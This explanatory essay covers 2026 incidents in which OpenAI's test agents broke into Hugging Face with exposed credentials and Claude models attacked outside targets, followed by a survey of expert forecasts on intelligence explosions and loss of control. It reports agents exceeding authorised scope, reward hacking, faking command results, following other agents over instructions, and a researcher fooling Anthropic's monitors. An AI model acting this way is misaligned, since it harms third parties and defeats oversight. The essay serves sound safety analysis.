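In one of these projects, agents targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for records that would show how the scoring worked. On 10 July, one agent found working login credentials that people had left exposed online, and the next day agents broke into the company's servers. About 700 took part, including over 90 percent of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours. OpenAI reports that the agents gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging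 Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

### What the agents were after

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They had an AI system tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

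| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer, or reaching it directly | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' records | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

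The tags, which METR did not have time to check carefully, suggest that about 60 of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records. OpenAI says instead that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR's account seems more plausible, since many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test.

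The 66 agents with a broader interest in access are the most relevant to the theory that power serves most goals. Agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help, but hoped to find something useful. They also obtained internet access and administrator credentials for OpenAI's software service, though METR isn't sure they ever used those credentials. The theory predicts that an agent will collect general-purpose access like this before it knows what the access is for.

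The same theory predicts that agents will protect themselves, but the evidence for this is more mixed. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their own run, because the results would help the others. One agent with a very large budget left was urged to end its run early. It believed it had already disqualified itself by seeing a flag, and reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It seems to have valued its survival more as a means to a passing score than for its own sake.

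The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One refused to join, and another would not delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. When an agent proposed emailing a real researcher from a hacked system to ask for data, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. Across all the transcripts, METR found that three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

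This account may be inaccurate for two reasons. First, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and once played down a deceptive act partly because other agents had approved it. Second, the agents tampered with records. At least 96 transcripts contained faked command results, although the ones METR found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs are separate from the transcripts.

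According to both reports, the agents' tampering targeted the automated scorer, and there was little sign that they were trying to deceive people. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would not look at their reasoning, so they had little reason to disguise it. Their reasoning is therefore better evidence of their motives than their answers to a researcher's questions would be.

### OpenAI's explanation and California's lawsuit

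OpenAI attributes the incident to reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the task as intended. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Some of the training tasks were accidentally impossible. In one, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time but had no way to set it. It took full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the model. Like the agent that learned to collect keys, the model may have sought access because it had learned to do so in training.

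The impossible tasks mattered a great deal. The 22 percent of tasks that had never been solved made up 93 percent of those discussed on the message board. In later experiments, adding the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial products cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Like the shutdown tests, this result suggests that clear instructions make a big difference.

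The incident looks less surprising in light of OpenAI's own timeline, although the company calls it an "outlier scenario". Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and on 27 June a security alert led staff to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, which would make it a public nuisance under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. Bonta called the hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to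 single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The court has to decide whether the company was careless, which is separate from what its agents were trying to do.

### Claude on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own security tests. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents. A much larger scan brought the total to four. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. One of the four was the Mythos 5 attack that Järviniemi and colleagues later recreated. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

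SecurityWeek reports that in the most recently discovered case, 87 percent of the model's reasoning treated its targets as part of the exercise, while only 1 percent raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party. Anthropic was less worried about this case than the others, largely because the model repeatedly tried to abandon the task once it found that its target was unreachable.

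An honest mistake explains that case well but explains Mythos 5's behavior poorly, because Mythos 5 still attacked after Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Anthropic also says that in all four incidents Claude kept to the exercise it had been given and never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done.

Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In tests run inside its own sandbox tooling, it found no model that had broken out to reach outside resources. Models had used various misconfigurations but did not compromise any system outside the sandbox. This is reassuring about Anthropic's own sandbox, but The Next Web reports that an outside partner built the tests in which all four attacks occurred. Anthropic also built a classifier that looks for escape attempts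 and unexpected internet access as they happen. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

### Could agents run without anyone knowing?

Months before these incidents, METR had examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

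According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. METR also reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment and relied more on real incidents, including cheating in its own tests.

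The opportunity for AI agents to misbehave depended partly on the companies' monitoring, which varied in quality. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. METR judged that this would be very hard for a current model, because the researcher planned the attempts in private notes, while a model has to do its hard thinking in writing that monitors could read.

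METR also concluded that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep it running if the company prioritized shutting it down. The agents were noticeably weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

The Hugging Face incident fits this assessment fairly well. The agents acted without permission for days before OpenAI understood what they were doing, but they lost their access once people started looking for them. OpenAI had launched the agents and was paying for their computers, so this wasn't quite a rogue deployment. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' infrastructure, in networks that are hard to contain.

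### What the incidents say about power and indifference

None of the published accounts describes an agent that wanted power for its own sake. As of its spring report, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken "egregious actions to gain long-term power". One of the main organisers on the message board seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after other agents found no connection to the test's target programs. An agent that valued access in itself would have had reason to stay, but this agent's run ended soon afterwards. METR's findings on motives also don't cover the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which it did not investigate.

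The incidents are much better evidence that agents will take access they shouldn't have in order to finish a task or find out how it will be scored. That is a weaker claim than the one about power-seeking, but breaking into a company's servers does the company just as much harm when the agent is only trying to get a good score.

The incidents also show two different ways of ignoring humans. Many of OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits and attacked it anyway, whereas one of Anthropic's models barely considered whether its targets were real. Better information might have prevented the second failure, but preventing the first would have required agents that gave more weight to what they already knew. Neither shows complete indifference, since some of OpenAI's agents limited what they were willing to do.

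The setting explains some of this behaviour. These agents had been told to hack something and ran without the safeguards of a commercial product. OpenAI had also trained its models to collaborate, so some agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. An agent may have had larger ambitions and kept them out of its written reasoning, but METR found that agents were poor at stealth, which is evidence against this.

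The rate of these incidents depends almost entirely on what one counts. Anthropic's first review found one incident for every 47,000 runs, while four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million. At OpenAI, over 90 percent of the agents already established on the message board joined the attack, but those 700 or so attackers were at most a few percent of all the agents launched. The attackers also read the same messages and copied one another, so their actions are closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

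Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That number excludes incidents that nobody noticed or disclosed, and it comes without a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work.

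## Forecasts and surveys of experts on both claims

Without such logs, nobody can work out how likely either claim is by counting cases. The probabilities people quote are judgements, often about different questions.

### What AI researchers answered in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest survey of AI researchers, which dates from October 2023 and is now mostly of historical interest. The survey went by email to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 replied.

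In the survey, 299 of the respondents judged the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" within five years. The median respondent gave the argument a 41 to 60 percent chance of being broadly correct, the same as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The responses behind that median varied widely. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29 percent of the 2016 respondents thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be correct, 21 percent thought the chances were about even, and 50 percent thought it was unlikely or quite unlikely.

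Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it is that global technological progress will be dramatically faster after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 20 percent for two years afterward and 80 percent for 30 years afterward.

These questions are about technology in general. Someone who expected AI research to speed up sharply while drug trials and factories continued at their usual pace could have rejected the argument and still expected an intelligence explosion. The answers are therefore better evidence of whether researchers expected a break in human history than of how fast they expected AI to progress.

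### METR's pilot with forecasters

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a smaller pilot survey on AI progress itself, run with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and ten "superforecasters", who have outstanding records at predicting world events. They forecast growth in effective compute, a measure that counts a better algorithm as the extra compute that would have produced the same gain. Each participant estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

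The experts gave a median probability of 20 percent, and the superforecasters 8 percent, to a burst that would compress a year of progress into four months. That is well short of an intelligence explosion. The burst would also have to start soon, because the last qualifying two-year period begins around the start of 2027.

METR then asked how the answers would change if AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18 percent, but the experts' rose only to 20.5 percent. Either the experts already expected AI to pass that test, or they thought passing it would show little. The experts put the chance above 50 percent if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even then.

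The two groups agreed quite closely about the pace of AI progress but disagreed far more about whether it would transform the world. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median was over 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Telling them to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration did not close the gap.

The medians come from only 18 participants, so a few different answers could change them. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and on several questions the participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

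### Clark, the AI Futures Project and Erdil

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a chance of over 60 percent that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark described a system that, when told to "make a better version of yourself," would do it without help. This is a forecast of recursive self-improvement without people, which would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion.

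The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times. Its founding scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), depicted an intelligence explosion in 2027, which its authors considered the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. The project forecasts three milestones:

- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
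- A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The dates moved earlier in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026):

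| Update | Forecast | Main new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo, previously late 2029) or mid-2030 (Eli Lifland, previously early 2032) | METR's time horizons were doubling faster than the project had assumed, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April; Kokotajlo gives a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 | Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding, and AI companies' revenue |
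| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027, according to all the authors; 35 to 65 percent for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The August and November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development down, so a pause would not prove them wrong.

In the August update, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their unaided speed, and that this gain was doubling every five months. He estimated that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20, or a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. The AI Futures Project points out that exaggeration by staff would distort this trend if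 it grew with each survey, but would have little effect if it stayed the same.

The November change was much larger. The forecasters calculated from METR's assessment that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of this by November at less than 4 percent. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

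When a model assigns a 4 percent chance to something and a measurement indicates that it has happened, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. The forecasters mostly attributed the mismatch to the model, but had not worked out what was wrong with it. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.24 instead of 1.7, which would give them much less reason to change the forecast.

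Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the chess-engine estimate of r, debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 27 November 2026). Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil argued that the evidence is too weak to give high odds to a feedback loop that runs for many orders of magnitude on a fixed supply of compute.

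Erdil gave a 20 percent chance to something like ten years of progress in six months, a twentyfold speed-up. The experts in METR's 2025 pilot gave the same chance to a threefold speed-up. So Erdil, the sceptic in this debate, seems to take an explosion more seriously than most people in the pilot did. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and automation by then would still transform the world within most people's working lives.

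### Questions about losing control

Surveys provide less evidence on the second claim because most of their questions are about outcomes, not an AI system's goals. The closest question in the 2023 survey was about how likely at least some leading AI systems were to have each of 11 traits in 2043. The median respondent gave only one trait, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance.

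That answer is hard to use because a single system would be enough, and the question doesn't say how much power counts. If collecting login credentials counts, OpenAI's agents already took actions to attain power when they broke into Hugging Face, though the respondents probably had something more sinister in mind.

Grace and colleagues also asked for the probability of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person saw one of three versions:

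| Version of the question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 19.4% | 10% |

The last version should have a lower answer than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way advances in AI could bring about such an outcome. But its median was twice as high, perhaps because mentioning a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

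None of these surveys included a question on whether a powerful AI would be indifferent to people. Disempowerment would include an AI takeover, a dictator using AI to rule the world, or people gradually handing every important decision to benevolent systems. A respondent who answered 10 percent might think indifference very likely but takeover hard, or the reverse.

"Loss of control" also has no agreed definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for AI that operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes cases where people passively give up control as well as those where AI undermines it, and reports that experts' views on its likelihood range from implausible to likely. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) found that companies differ too. Meta concentrates on failures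 of its ability to understand and oversee its systems, while xAI measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy.

Two recent studies do not isolate the risk of AI seeking power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts, but its category for the loss of human agency includes people becoming "cognitively enfeebled" by relying on AI. One anonymous expert gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if things go on as they are, and 5 percent with practical safeguards. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population. That definition could include an accident but excludes a bloodless takeover.

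Individual forecasters have given more specific estimates about losing control of AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano gave a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, and a 50 percent chance that pressing ahead as fast as possible ends disastrously. Kokotajlo told Patel that without a substantial slowdown people would probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years, but he did not think everyone would probably be dead by then.

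The debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil came closer than any of the surveys to addressing whether powerful AI would be indifferent to humans. They disagreed, without giving numerical estimates, about how well AI systems would treat humans they greatly outnumber and outthink, and about how much it matters that today's systems mostly seem nice.

### Who answers, and who shares evidence

Only 15 percent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part. To reduce the effect of interest in the subject on who responded, they kept their emails vague and offered $50. They found no sign of a bias large enough to change the results much. Older surveys were more exposed to this kind of bias. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises polls by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run.

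In extreme cases, self-selection can change survey results a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event gave a median answer of about 50 percent to a question adapted from one that AI researchers had answered with 5 percent. The wording and dates differed somewhat, but people who attend a talk on existential risk are probably more worried about it than most.

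For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to an interview in August and September 2025, and 25 accepted. They found some of the 182 by searching for papers using terms such as "intelligence explosion". All but two of those interviewed were comfortable treating an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research, though academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more because they see unreleased models, but they also have more reason to believe that their work will change the world.

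Forecasters have different incentives. Clark helped found a company that benefits when people think its technology is powerful, and Axios called the research agenda that accompanied the forecast partly "a positioning play". The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause or slow down, and a date in 2027 makes that more urgent. These incentives are reasons to look at the evidence behind a forecast, though they do not make it wrong.

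Much of that evidence is the same. METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's change in November. Three days later, Patel (2026) cited the same assessment in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* and thanked Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for helping with the essay. The two changes of mind are therefore not independent, since both rest at least partly on one report.

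The same problem arises within the project. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, coding speed and revenue all led to similar dates in August. But he had guessed the key numbers for all three, relying partly on Lifland's opinion for one. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing their numbers, but admitted that they might still have leaned towards what they already believed.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

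Experts greatly underestimated how fast AI would advance in mathematics. The 2023 respondents expected it to take 27 years before AI had an even chance of being able to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems worth $1 million each. According to Victoria Bazir, a later expert panel gave a 20 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to do so, by 2030. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved in November 2026.

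That panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, also underestimated AI on a hard programming test. In late 2025 its median expert predicted a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* came out, GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 percent. A reader pointed out that the test had just 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, only two more than earlier models had solved between them.

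*AI 2027*, by contrast, at first predicted faster progress than occurred. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. They had predicted a score of 85 percent on one coding benchmark by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. Their forecast of $18 billion in revenue for OpenAI was close to the actual figure of about $20 billion. Most importantly for an intelligence explosion, they overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. By the end of 2025, the speed-up had only reached about the level they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

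By August, the overall estimate had risen to 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. In November, the authors judged that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The forecast had moved away from 2027 and back within about 20 months, so another large revision in either direction would not be surprising.

Forecasters who did well on benchmark scores or revenue have not shown that they can predict an intelligence explosion, because none has happened yet. Some related predictions can be checked soon, though. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave about a 6 percent chance to Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. For 2027 as a whole, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
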